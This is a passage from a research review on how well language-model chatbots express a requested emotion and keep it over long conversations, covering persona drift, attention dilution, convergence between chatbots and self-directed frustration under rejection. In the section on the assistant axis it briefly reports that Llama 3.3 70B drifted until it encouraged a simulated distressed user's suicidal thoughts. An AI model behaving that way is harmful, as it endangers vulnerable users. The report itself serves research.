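These corrected figures are only a guide, because the supposed ceiling of 0.680 comes from human comments. GPT-4 turbo exceeded it, scoring 0.824 on the question about nature and urban development. But GoEmotions has few labels for sleepy or listless states, so even a perfect low-energy reply may have no label close to its target.

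### Which models did worst, and why

When the requested emotion was given as a pair of numbers, GPT-3.5 turbo and Llama 3 8B were clearly the weakest. When it was given as a word, Llama 3 8B had the highest score of all and GPT-3.5 turbo overtook GPT-4. The twelve words don't correspond exactly to the twelve pairs of numbers, but a jump from 0.147 to 0.524 is probably too large to be explained by that mismatch. GPT-3.5 turbo could express emotions well enough but was bad at working out which emotion a pair of coordinates stood for.

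Ishikawa and Yoshino conclude that size is not the deciding factor, because GPT-3.5 turbo did worse than the smaller Llama 3 8B, and they suggest that training data and alignment matter more. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, since GPT-3.5 turbo failed mainly with numbers. The two Llama 3 models support the conclusion about size better, because the 70B model scored much higher than the 8B with numbers (0.528 to 0.319) but slightly lower with words.

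Newer models didn't reliably do better either. GPT-4o scored below the older GPT-4 on all ten questions with numbers, though the two were level with words. The top three models are too close to rank. GPT-4's averages for individual questions ran from 0.21 to 0.74, so its overall score has a 95% margin of about 0.13 either way. The order can also be quite different in another experiment. Alsadhan found GPT-4o and Gemini among the most reliable models and Llama the weakest on most emotions, whereas Llama 3 70B beat both GPT-4o and Gemini here.

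Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes dropped the role altogether, and answered the question about freedom partly by saying that it was just a language model. The score didn't reflect this because the classifier detects only emotion.

### Are numbers a bad way to ask?

Choudhury, Kumar and Martin (2025), in *GPT's Devastated and LLaMA's Content*, compared four ways of requesting an emotion. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B wrote sentences from three keywords and an emotion. The prompt gave the emotion as a word, an emoji, numbers for valence, arousal and dominance, or the same three scales in words such as "high" and "very low". Readers saw four sentences, one from each kind of prompt, and chose the one that best fitted the emotion.

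When readers were shown the emotion as a word, they picked the sentence written from that word 61.9% of the time for GPT-4 Turbo and 57.5% for Llama. Guessing would give 25%. Sentences written from numbers did badly even when readers were shown the numbers, although those readers may have had trouble interpreting them. Putting the scales into words helped GPT-4 Turbo a lot, with a match rate of 52.0%, but helped Llama only a little, with a match rate of 31.2%.

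A later experiment suggests that requesting an emotion with numbers works better for valence than for arousal. In *VA-DPO*, Kim (2026) used a system prompt that told Llama 3.1 8B to respond with a given valence and arousal. Over 1,000 requests, the correlation between the requested and measured values was 0.80 for valence and 0.46 for arousal. Adding four examples to the prompt raised these to 0.85 and 0.59. Some of the gap comes from the checker, whose agreement with human ratings was also much lower for arousal (0.55) than for valence (0.79). Correlation is a lenient test here too, because a model whose replies were always too calm by the same amount could still have a perfect correlation.

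A developer who needs a particular emotion should probably name it. Numbers make sense for gradual changes, such as from irritation to fury, but those changes depend on arousal, which is the hardest scale to control with prompts.

### What human readers find

Even small models do very well at expressing a requested emotion under easy conditions. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had six models describe an imagined scene that would make them happy, sad, angry or anxious, in about 100 words and without naming the emotion. A language model then sorted the scenes into the four emotions, and its labels matched the requested emotion 96% of the time. Three people who sorted 80 of the scenes averaged 95%. Larger models again did not reliably do better. Gemma 3 4B made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b, the largest of the six, had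 the highest error rate, at 7.5%.

The four emotions are easy to tell apart, and the models could invent any events. One angry scene, for example, is about a friend who loses a job to someone who had contributed nothing. A chatbot that must respond angrily to a description of a yellow kitchen has less freedom, because it has to find something in the kitchen to be angry about.

In *Disentangling Emotion Understanding and Generation in Large Language Models*, Jafari, Lefever and Hoste (2026) gave five models a harder task. The models removed the emotion from transcripts of YouTube monologues, such as book and film reviews, and then added a requested emotion. They had to change as little as possible and were not allowed to name the emotion. Five readers labelled each result as disappointment, disgust, confusion, contentment, joy, surprise or neutral.

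GPT-4.1 did best, with an F1 of 0.72 averaged over the seven labels. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.71, Llama 3.1 8B 0.65, and Mistral NeMo and GPT-4o-mini 0.60 each. GPT-4.1's results for the separate emotions imply that readers recognised the requested one in 205 of 277 texts (74%). They recognised disappointment 88% of the time but contentment only 47%, often because contentment, joy and neutral text are hard to tell apart. Readers agreed only moderately with each other (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.38 to 0.45), so no model could realistically have scored perfectly. The labels also omit anger, fear and sadness, three of the six basic emotions, so the scores are a poor guide to how well models express those.

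Jafari and colleagues then rescored the same texts and readers' answers with rules that give a smaller penalty for confusing similar emotions. GPT-4.1's score rose from 0.72 to 0.88 with penalties written by hand, and to 0.96 with penalties derived from a model of word sentiment.

Automatic checkers can vary even more. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Emotional Text Generation in LLMs* (Jafari, Lefever and Hoste, 2026) compared 13 automatic measures with human evaluations. The best measure, which had GPT-5-nano recognise the emotion after a single example, had a correlation above 0.99 with the human results. Another measure that used GPT-5-nano had a negative correlation, so a strong judge model evidently doesn't guarantee a sound measurement.

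### Too much emotion

Most of these scores are higher when the emotion is exaggerated, because blatant emotions are easier to detect. In *ExpressivityBench*, Tint, Sagar and colleagues (2026) had seven models write poems that each conveyed one of seven emotions, including joy, sadness, surprise and hate, without naming it. GPT-4o then guessed the emotion. The score is the fraction of uncertainty about the requested emotion that the guess removes, from 0 if the guess is uninformative to 1 if it always identifies the emotion.

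Human poems scored 0.23 for adherence, and the models scored 2.2 to 3.3 times as much, or roughly 0.50 to 0.76. The comparison is unfair to the poets, who had not set out to convey exactly one emotion from a list, while the models were also told to avoid the other six. GPT-4o, which scored highest, also graded its own output. Tint and colleagues suggest that models may overuse emotional keywords until the text sounds unnatural. Such text would still score well for adherence, even if a game character said "my blood boils" in every scene.

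### The present position

The experiments published in 2026 all used models from 2025 or earlier. Current models probably handle a plain request for anger or joy at least as well as GPT-4.1, but that is a guess, and GPT-4o's results compared with GPT-4's are a reason not to assume it.

A high score on one reply is also weak evidence of how the model will do on the next. The instruction is only a few lines above the reply, and no earlier turns compete with it. Most of the tests had no conversation partner, and Ishikawa and Yoshino's questions came from a user with no particular mood. *Don't Get Too Excited* (2025) treats the ability to convey an emotion as a preliminary check and runs it on 12 open-weight models in its first experiment. The chatbot in the kitchen conversation would have passed this check, because its first reply was properly angry.

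Staying angry is harder for a chatbot when the user is cheerful, because every reply must go against a tendency to answer joyful messages with joy. Schaaff and colleagues also gave ChatGPT thousands of opening messages from human conversations, this time without requesting any emotion. Their classifier found joy in 96% of the replies to joyful messages and 58% of the replies to angry ones.

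## Does the emotion last over many turns?

Suppose a chatbot expresses the requested emotion in 95% of its turns, and each turn succeeds or fails independently. The chance that 20 turns in a row succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The table gives the same calculation for other rates. Its first row uses 74%, the share of GPT-4.1's texts in which readers in Jafari and colleagues' study recognised the requested emotion.

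| Turns that express the requested emotion | All 5 right | All 10 right | All 20 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A perfect conversation is a harsh standard, since a chatbot that is right 95% of the time still gets 19 turns out of 20 right on average. How much the one wrong turn matters depends on the use. One cheerful line from a furious game character is a small flaw, but a simulated patient who stops seeming depressed for one reply could spoil the exercise for a trainee therapist.

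The same arithmetic applies to the checker. If a checker labels 95% of turns correctly, a chatbot that expresses the right emotion on every turn will get a perfect score in only 36% of its 20-turn conversations. If the checker labels 80% correctly, the figure is about 1%. The share of perfect conversations is therefore a poor measure unless the checker is almost never wrong.

### Why turns are not independent

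Each reply becomes part of the text from which the model generates the next one, so an angry reply makes another angry reply more likely, and a lapse can lead to more lapses. Suppose an angry turn follows an angry turn 98% of the time but follows a lapse only 38% of the time. In the long run, 95% of turns are angry. The chance of 20 angry turns in a row is 65%, compared with 36% if each turn had an independent 95% chance of being angry, but a lapse lasts 2.6 turns on average instead of about one.

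The average can also hide a decline. If adherence falls evenly from 100% in the first turn to 90% in the twentieth, the average is 95% and the chance of a perfect conversation is about 36%, as in the first example, but most of the errors come late. Only separate scores for each turn can show the decline.

The other speaker matters too. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates between language models on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies settled into a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, they tended to move towards each other's style, but some moved much further than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little and strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. None of the debaters had an assigned emotion, so this is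 only indirect evidence that a cheerful partner could pull a chatbot away from anger.

A decline over the first ten turns also needn't continue at the same rate. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off around a stable value in rewriting tasks and simulated user conversations. A chatbot that expresses half as much anger by the tenth turn as it did at the start may stay near that level.

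### Twelve small models and a scripted partner

The most direct evidence on emotion comes from the two experiments in *Don't Get Too Excited*. The researchers gave each chatbot a mood and a short identity, such as Ana, a 17-year-old Spanish woman. They described the mood on two five-step scales, from "very negative" to "very positive" and from "very calm" to "very excited", which allows 25 combinations. They stated the mood in the system prompt and instructed the model to reply in a way that reflected it.

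In the first experiment, the partner was a simple program that recited neutral lines regardless of the answers. The researchers tested 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 1.6 to 27 billion parameters, and collected 250 replies from each. An automatic scorer, trained on 34 collections of texts that people had rated, estimated the valence and arousal of every reply.

The results are *rank correlations*. A value of 1 means the replies fall in exactly the same order as the requests, from most negative to most positive or from calmest to most excited, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The table shows the four models with the highest averages. For the last two columns, the researchers added example sentences in the requested mood to the prompt.

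| Model | Valence | Arousal | Valence, with examples | Arousal, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.44 |

Without examples, the other eight models scored between 0.15 and 0.51 for valence and no higher than 0.27 for arousal. Three of them had slightly negative correlations for arousal, so their replies were no more agitated when the prompt asked for agitation. Size again explained little of the difference between models. Llama 3.2, one of the smallest models tested, had the best average without examples, and Gemma 2, the largest, came fourth.

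Like other correlations, these don't show an error that shifts every reply by the same amount. The researchers did find such an error, as the models' replies tended to be more positive and calmer than the prompt specified.

### Opposite moods in one conversation

The main experiment tested the four best models in 20-round conversations. Two chatbots running the same model talked to each other, each with its own identity and mood, and the scorer rated every turn. The researchers wrote the opening line to suit the first speaker's mood, and the models wrote the rest.

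In ten conversations with each model, the requested moods were random. The replies were again milder than requested, especially for unpleasant moods, where they were often more than two steps too positive. Two steps is the difference between "very negative" and "neutral".

The researchers then ran ten more conversations for each of three pairs of contrasting moods. The table shows how far apart the two speakers were in the first and last rounds.

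| Requested moods | Scale | Llama 3 | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive and excited; very negative and excited | Valence | 2.0 → 0.2 | 2.0 → 0.4 | 2.2 → 0.2 | 1.9 → 1.4 |
| | Arousal | 0.3 → 0.6 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.6 → 0.9 |
| Very negative and excited; neutral and calm | Valence | 1.3 → 0.0 | 1.0 → 0.0 | 1.2 → 0.0 | 1.1 → 0.8 |
| | Arousal | 1.8 → 0.1 | 1.9 → 0.2 | 1.2 → 0.0 | 1.7 → 0.1 |
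| Very positive and excited; neutral and calm | Valence | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.5 → 0.2 | 0.5 → 0.2 | 0.4 → 0.4 |
| | Arousal | 1.4 → 0.3 | 2.2 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 0.3 | 2.0 → 0.3 |

"Very positive" and "very negative" are four steps apart on the scale in the prompt. If the table uses the same steps, as it appears to, the speakers expressed only about half of that contrast in the first round. From the first round to the last, the gap shrank by about nine tenths for the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 speakers and by about a quarter for the Mistral speakers.

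Mistral looks much steadier than the other models, but only on valence. When one speaker was asked to be excited and the other calm, the arousal gap between the Mistral speakers fell from 1.7 to 0.1 and from 2.0 to 0.3, much as it did for the other models. A developer who wanted a furious character would have got one that stayed displeased but calmed down.

A steady score is not always a good one, as the valence figures for the third pair show. The valence gap between the Mistral speakers stayed at 0.4 throughout, but the prompt had asked for a difference of two steps. The Llama 3 speakers had no valence gap in the first round, so it could not shrink in later rounds.

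Comparing only the first and last rounds also does not show when the change happened. In the first pair, the two Gemma 2 speakers reached the same valence by round 8. The Llama 3 speakers stayed well apart for most of the conversation, with an average gap of 1.31, and converged only near the end. Llama 3 would have been a reasonable choice for playing a character in a bad mood over ten rounds, and Gemma 2 a poor one, even though the two models' results after 20 rounds are nearly identical.

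In one of the Llama 3.2 conversations, Alex is supposed to be very negative and very excited, and Marie very positive and very excited. Alex opens by predicting "another disaster" (the researchers' line), and Marie laughs it off. In the next turn Alex is indignant and calls Marie impossible, but adds, "I love that about you". One turn later Alex is pumping a fist in the air and agreeing to the adventure. Alex stays as excited as the prompt requires, but the displeasure is gone by the third turn, a change that a checker measuring only arousal would have missed.

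### What could have closed the gap

The experiment can't establish whether Marie cheered Alex up. Alex, the negative speaker, might have cheered up anyway as the conversation grew longer, and the experiment had no 20-round conversation in which the partner stayed neutral whatever the negative speaker said. The negative speaker's valence also rose when the partner was neutral and calm, but this fits either explanation, since that partner was also a chatbot and its replies changed too.

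The conversations also tended to end early. The speakers would say goodbye, sometimes after about ten exchanges, and then repeat their farewells until the 20 rounds were up. In the published example, Ana and Jacob exchange farewells for 13 rounds after the conversation is effectively over, sometimes using only emojis. Polite farewells sound much alike whoever writes them, so they would shrink the gap in the last round even if both moods had lasted until the first goodbye. This may partly explain why the Llama 3 speakers converged so late. The paper doesn't report how often these loops occurred, so we can't tell how much of the result they explain.

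The scripted opening line, which was written to be unmistakable, inflates the gap in the first round. The gap between the first two turns that the model wrote itself may well have been smaller.

The paper reports that the scorer's correlation with human ratings is 0.592 for valence and 0.719 for arousal, but the introduction describes the same scoring method as better at valence, so the two figures may be swapped. Either way, the scorer is too weak to settle small differences, and no human readers checked these conversations. A drop from 2.0 to 0.2 is large enough to be clear despite considerable scoring error, but ten conversations are too few to tell whether Llama 3.2's final 0.4 really differs from Gemma 2's 0.2.

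The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that a mood set once in the system prompt often failed to last 20 rounds when paired with a contrasting mood. It covers four small models, all since replaced by newer ones.

### Characters that fade

Most research on long conversations has studied assigned characters, or *personas*, rather than emotions. The two subjects overlap because a persona usually includes a temperament, but a model playing an angry vampire can stop acting like a vampire and still sound angry, or the reverse.

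In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) criticise experiments in which two models talk to each other, because the effect of the conversation's length is hard to separate from the effect of the partner. They instead used fixed lists of user messages, which did not depend on the chatbot's replies. Seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, each played eight fictional characters, among them the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, for 102 rounds. In each conversation, the user either interviewed the character about its life and opinions or asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon.

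A judge model rated the replies from 1 to 5 on the character's knowledge, its style and whether it stayed in role. In the ordinary conversations, the ratings were significantly lower than at the start by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, they became significantly lower only in the final rounds. The ordinary conversations are probably the better guide to a requested emotion, because a user chatting about kitchen paint isn't asking the chatbot about its anger. The results at round 7 also matter far more in practice than those at round 102, because the full conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chats.

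The models gradually lost their characters and returned to their usual manner. Luz de Araujo and colleagues searched for word patterns that distinguished a model in character from the same model without one, such as "Magnificent" for the conceited hunter Gaston. They found 41% fewer of these patterns after the full conversation than at the start, with a 95% interval of 37% to 46%. Larger models lost less of the character, although even the largest lost a significant amount. The conversations all fitted well within the models' input limits, so the models could still use the character description. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises one common explanation, that the system prompt loses influence as the text after it grows.

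The style rating includes tone, and a separate personality interview covered how prone the character was to anger and anxiety, but none of the measures directly identifies the emotion in a given turn. The judge was also only roughly reliable. When one of the researchers rated 50 of the same replies, the two scores matched exactly for 64% of them and were within one point for 94%.

### A probe about stress

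Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, gave each persona an emotional state, such as anxious or calm, and a strength from mild to severe. In the experiment on drift, 50 personas each had three conversations of up to 20 turns, with GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen-Plus playing both sides.

At intervals, the researchers asked the persona a question outside the conversation and compared the answer with the one it had given before the conversation began. They converted both answers into vectors that represent their meaning and measured

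drift = 1 − cosine similarity

which is 0 when the two vectors point the same way. The question they used for emotion was how the persona usually copes with stress or uncertainty. That is a question about habits. A persona could give the same answer about coping every time while its turns went from anxious to cheerful, and the measured drift would be close to zero.

The effect sizes in the paper are also easy to misread, because they measure how much drift fell when the software marked each earlier turn as the speaker's own or the partner's, not how much the personas drifted in the first place. For the emotion question, they were −0.75 for GPT-4o-mini, −0.41 for Qwen-Plus and −0.27 for DeepSeek-V3.2. These are values of *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. On the drift measure itself, which runs from 0 to 2, the reductions were between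 0.03 and 0.04.

A second result is more relevant to Alex and Marie. Luo and Laban also looked for *echoing*, in which one speaker takes on the role of the other, as when someone who came for advice starts giving it. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations in the usual format, depending on the models, and in none of the relabelled ones. Some of the convergence between chatbots in other experiments may therefore come from confusion over who said what. A chatbot talking to a human may be less prone to this confusion, because its turns and the user's already have different labels.

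### Drift in the other direction

A chatbot's portrayal of a character doesn't always weaken during a conversation. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), five models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played patients through nine exchanges of neutral conversation. Each simulated patient completed a standard questionnaire on eating disorder symptoms after the third, sixth and ninth exchanges, with 20 runs per condition. Scores rose for four of the five models, mainly on the questions about restricting food, and fell slightly for GPT OSS.

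These patients became more ill than described, although nothing in the conversation gave them a reason to. The questionnaire measures symptoms the patients report, so it doesn't show whether they also sounded more distressed. But if a requested emotion can intensify in the same way, a chatbot told to be mildly irritated could end up furious.

### Twenty-three models and one long coding session

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether long programming sessions change the ordinary assistant manner of newer models. The researchers took a real session between a developer and Claude, with 1,242 user turns, and stopped it at 12 points. At each point they gave a model the recent part of the transcript and an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A model that normally says it has no preferences might now choose Python and explain why. As a control,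 they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant. The drift score is the average after the filler minus the average after the real session. It was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.83, GPT-5 scored 0.28, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored −0.05, which is essentially no drift. Kimi K2.6 had the highest score, 1.00, but that score comes from only one of the 12 points.

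The drift came early. In a closer look at four Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 had a drift score of 0.68 after one step of the session, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.04 after five steps and 0.68 after 25. Ding and colleagues then tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 57 sessions and found that the drift was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. This differs from the gradual loss of character in *Persistent Personas?* and means that a test of a few turns can sometimes be as informative as one of a thousand turns.

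The measured drift depended on the judge. Across the 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the average drift at 0.17 and a GPT judge scored it at −0.12, so they disagreed even on its direction. A combined score from five judges was 0.04. The judges agreed that Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, so the comparison between models is more trustworthy than any single figure.

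In September 2026, the researchers added three newer models. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 1.20, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.16 and GPT-6 0.01. Evidently, not all newer models are steadier, and two models from the same company can differ more than two from rival companies.

*CONTEXTECHO* is the best evidence on recent models, but it studies their default manner. Nobody asked the models to play a character or express an emotion, and much of the drift was toward sounding more personal. The paper can't show how long the same models would stay angry if asked to.

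### A hundred turns of sarcasm

The closest thing to a long test of a fixed emotion is a study of two styles. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, told DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to be either cynical and sarcastic or cold and impersonal, while still helping the user. They also ran each model without a style instruction. The user's messages came from 100 scripts of 100 turns each, covering entertainment, money, medicine and mental health. Every model received the same scripts in every condition, which produced 90,000 replies. The researchers calibrated a language model against human ratings and used it to score each reply for negative emotion, empathy and other qualities.

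The scripts were fixed, so any fading of the sarcasm could not be due to users becoming nicer in response. Reani and colleagues treat a return to a model's default manner as a sign of how much control the company behind it keeps over how it talks.

Sarcasm is a manner of speaking and can go with anger, disgust or amusement. The cold style is even further from the six basic emotions, because it means showing as little emotion as possible. All three models are also much less capable than current ones.

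No published study appears to have given a current frontier model one fixed emotion, such as anger or sadness, and checked every turn of a long conversation. GPT-6's near-zero drift in the coding test is a reason to expect frontier models to do better than the small Llama and Gemma models did. But that test only required GPT-6 to keep sounding like an assistant, which a chatbot that must stay angry about a yellow kitchen has to avoid in every reply.

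## Why does a requested emotion weaken or change?

The chatbot in the kitchen conversation may have stopped expressing anger because the instruction was several messages back, because the user was cheerful, or because chatbots normally answer good news with congratulations. In other conversations the task adds an emotion, for example when a user rejects every answer. These causes can act together, and nobody appears to have measured how much each contributes. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on related problems, such as chatbots gradually ceasing to follow an instruction or play a character.

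### The instruction gets less attention

When a language model generates a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and tokens with larger weights have more influence on the result. Engineers call this *attention*. The weights add up to 1, so new text takes its share from older text. If a model spread its attention evenly, a system prompt of P tokens followed by t tokens of conversation would receive

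share = P / (P + t)

A 50-token prompt would get 10% of the attention after 450 tokens of conversation and 1% after 4,950.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed that chatbots stop following their instructions because their attention to those instructions declines. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. Afterwards, they replaced the partner's message in each round with a test question and had the chatbot answer that instead. A short program scored the answer, for example by estimating how likely it was to be in French. Across 200 conversations, the chatbots gradually stopped following their prompts within eight rounds. This also happened when the partner had no system prompt.

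One of the sample prompts is a request for an emotion: "You are very happy! Always respond with lots of joy." The matching test question is about the chatbot's most disappointing experience. But the published scores are averages over many kinds of instruction, including languages and answer formats, so they don't show how long the chatbot kept responding with joy.

Li and colleagues made the attention measurements on a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. They plot one of its many attention heads, the parallel units that compute the weights. The system prompt's share of attention stayed almost level while the chatbot was writing and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If attention had been spread evenly, that share would have declined smoothly. They explain that the chatbot's own words stay close to the prompt in the model's internal space, while the user's words bring in new material, but they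 prove this only for a simplified model.

Li and colleagues call the link between attention and drift a hypothesis because they had only seen the two occur together. They tested it by raising the prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, so that a share of 4% becomes 20% when k = 0.5. With the larger share, the chatbot followed its prompt better but did worse on a general knowledge test.

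Xiang (2026) measured the fading more directly in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same text, and compared the model's internal activations along that text, so any difference came from the prompts. Beyond the first few layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^−α, where t is the length of the shared text and α is between 0.55 and 0.7. When the text was ten times as long, about 20% to 28% of the difference remained.

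Xiang then gave the prompt enough extra attention to cancel the dilution. In the deepest layer reported for one model, α fell from 0.65 to 0.25, which means that ten times as much text would leave 56% of the difference instead of 22%. A placebo boost of the same strength had no comparable effect. This is good evidence that lost attention makes a prompt's trace fade, at least in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters processing encyclopedia articles. In multi-turn conversations, the extra attention produced only a trend towards better adherence.

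The design also leaves out the chatbot's own angry replies, which could keep the anger going even if the instruction has little influence left.

*Drift No More?* found that drift levelled off, whereas one would expect it to continue throughout the conversation if distance were the only cause. The paper explains this with a restoring force, meaning that the further a model had drifted at one turn, the more it tended to come back at the next. That pattern is weaker evidence for a restoring force than it seems, because noisy measurements also produce it, since an unusually high reading is usually followed by a lower one.

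If distance from the instruction were the main cause of drift, repeating the instruction close to the next reply should also undo most of it. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, where GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models played students with ADHD, repeating the whole persona reduced the rate of drift by only 35% to 38%. A few sentences in the same position about the particular behaviours that had become too weak or too strong reduced it by 87%. Distance can't explain this gap, because it was the same in both cases. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the targeted sentences drew on the same ratings that measured the drift, and each intervention applied to a single reply.

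### The pull of the usual assistant

After a language model has learned to continue text, its developers train it to play one character, a helpful assistant. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models in long conversations lost their assigned characters and returned to their usual manner. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed a way to use a model's activations to measure how close it is to that default character, and applied it to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

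They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as jester, ghost and consultant, using five prompts per role. A judge model filtered out answers in which the model had not taken on the role. Averaging the activations over the remaining answers gave a vector for each role, and the same questions without a role gave a vector for the default assistant. The axis is the difference:

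axis = default assistant vector − average of the vectors for fully played roles

Projecting a reply onto the axis gives its position:

position = (average activation of the reply · axis) / length of the axis

The higher the value, the more the activations resemble those of the ordinary assistant rather than those of other characters. Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, without using the assistant. They found a similar direction, with the assistant close to one end.

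The assistant's end also seems to be the calm end. In a parallel analysis of 240 traits, the main dimension ran from "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" to "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter". An angry character presumably lies closer to "bitter", so it would lose its anger as it moved back towards the assistant, while a character that the developer wanted calm would lose very little of its calm.

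When Lu and colleagues changed the activations to move a model slightly away from the assistant end of the axis, the model became more likely to take on a role completely. Moving it further often produced a mystical or theatrical style, whatever the role.

They then tracked the models' positions through conversations of up to 15 turns. Coding and other practical tasks kept the models near the assistant end. The models drifted most in therapy-like conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in philosophical conversations about their own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

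These models began as the assistant and moved away from it, so the conversations don't show how quickly an assigned character, such as an angry one, returns to the polite default. They do suggest that how strongly a model tends toward its default depends on the subject. A chatbot told to be furious may calm down sooner while helping with code than while a user describes their troubles. That would fit the faster fading that Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw during ordinary requests for help. But a model that leaves its default during an emotional conversation won't necessarily express the emotion that the developer requested.

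### The mood of the other speaker

Li and colleagues also tested whether each chatbot picked up its partner's instruction. For instance, if one chatbot was told only to speak French and its partner was told to be joyful, they checked whether the first became joyful too. They asked each chatbot the test question written for its partner's prompt, and the answers increasingly followed that prompt over the eight rounds. The chatbots never saw their partners' instructions, so they can only have picked up the behaviour from their partners' messages.

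Ko and Geiping measured this kind of influence in their 20-turn debates. They converted each debater's final message into a vector and compared it with two reference points: where the model ended up when it debated a copy of itself, and where its partner ended up when it did the same. The resulting score, called pull here, is 0 if the model ended at its own reference point (measured along the line between the two) and 1 if it reached its partner's. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27. Across 17 pairs of models, the two debaters' final messages were 24% closer together than their reference points, but this varied from 68% closer to slightly further apart.

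These vectors mix style, content and tone. A judge model scored the tone of each message separately. From the first few turns to the last few, the average positivity score rose from 0.16 to 0.48 and the negativity score fell from 0.31 to 0.13. Agreement also rose, although the system prompts gave the debaters opposite opinions on subjects such as the death penalty.

Ko and Geiping also ran a classifier with the 28 GoEmotions categories on every sentence and averaged its probabilities over each message, weighting longer sentences more. Anger and disgust hardly appeared, with average probabilities of 0.004 or less for every model. Admiration changed much more, and the last column below shows how much more or less of it other models expressed when debating the model in that row than when debating themselves.

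| Model | Admiration, turns 1–3 | Admiration, turns 18–20 | Effect on partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.059 | 0.213 | +0.036 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.064 | 0.161 | +0.049 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.026 | 0.136 | +0.032 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.046 | 0.097 | −0.039 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.037 | 0.029 | −0.061 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.028 | 0.019 | −0.065 |

In one debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite stopped arguing and thanked each other turn after turn. Grok remained the most adversarial model, and its partners became less admiring.

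Two chatbots with the same friendly default can also develop this warmth when neither starts out cheerful. GPT-4o mini, for example, ended up exchanging compliments with a copy of itself. In one explanation that Ko and Geiping cite for a similar pattern in Claude, each speaker returns a slightly more positive version of what it received, and the increase compounds. Imitation, a shared default or both could explain why opposite moods converged in *Don't Get Too Excited*.

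None of these debaters was told to stay angry. Such an instruction might have made their emotions shift less, and how firmly they held their assigned opinions gives a rough idea of how much less. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to soften their opinions, and some GPT debaters even switched sides, while Grok kept a strongly supportive stance throughout. A user's good mood may therefore affect some models far more than others.

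### Pressure from the task

A conversation can also produce an emotion that nobody requested. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models a series of tasks and rejected every answer. The tasks were number puzzles with no solution, factual questions, matters of opinion or requests taken from real chats. The rejections were usually neutral ("No, that's not right. Try again."), but in some tests they were aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4,000 responses from each model for frustration from 0 to 10, where 5 or more counted as strong negative emotion. A second judge, GPT-5 mini, rescored 260 of the responses, and its scores were within one point of Claude's on 78% of them.

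In the longest test, models faced an impossible puzzle and seven neutral rejections over eight turns. Over 70% of the runs with Gemma 3 27B showed strong negative emotion, compared with under 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the eighth. At a score of 6 it wrote, "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem", and at 10 its writing became incoherent, with capitals and crying emojis. Gemini 2.5 Flash also berated itself but remained coherent. GPT-5.2 kept to the mathematics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote at most an occasional "ugh".

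This drift runs opposite to the debates, which grew friendlier, so chatbots don't simply become more positive as a conversation gets longer. The test can't fully separate the effect of pressure from the effect of length, because every extra turn brought another rejection. Each turn also added another unhappy reply to the text Gemma was continuing.

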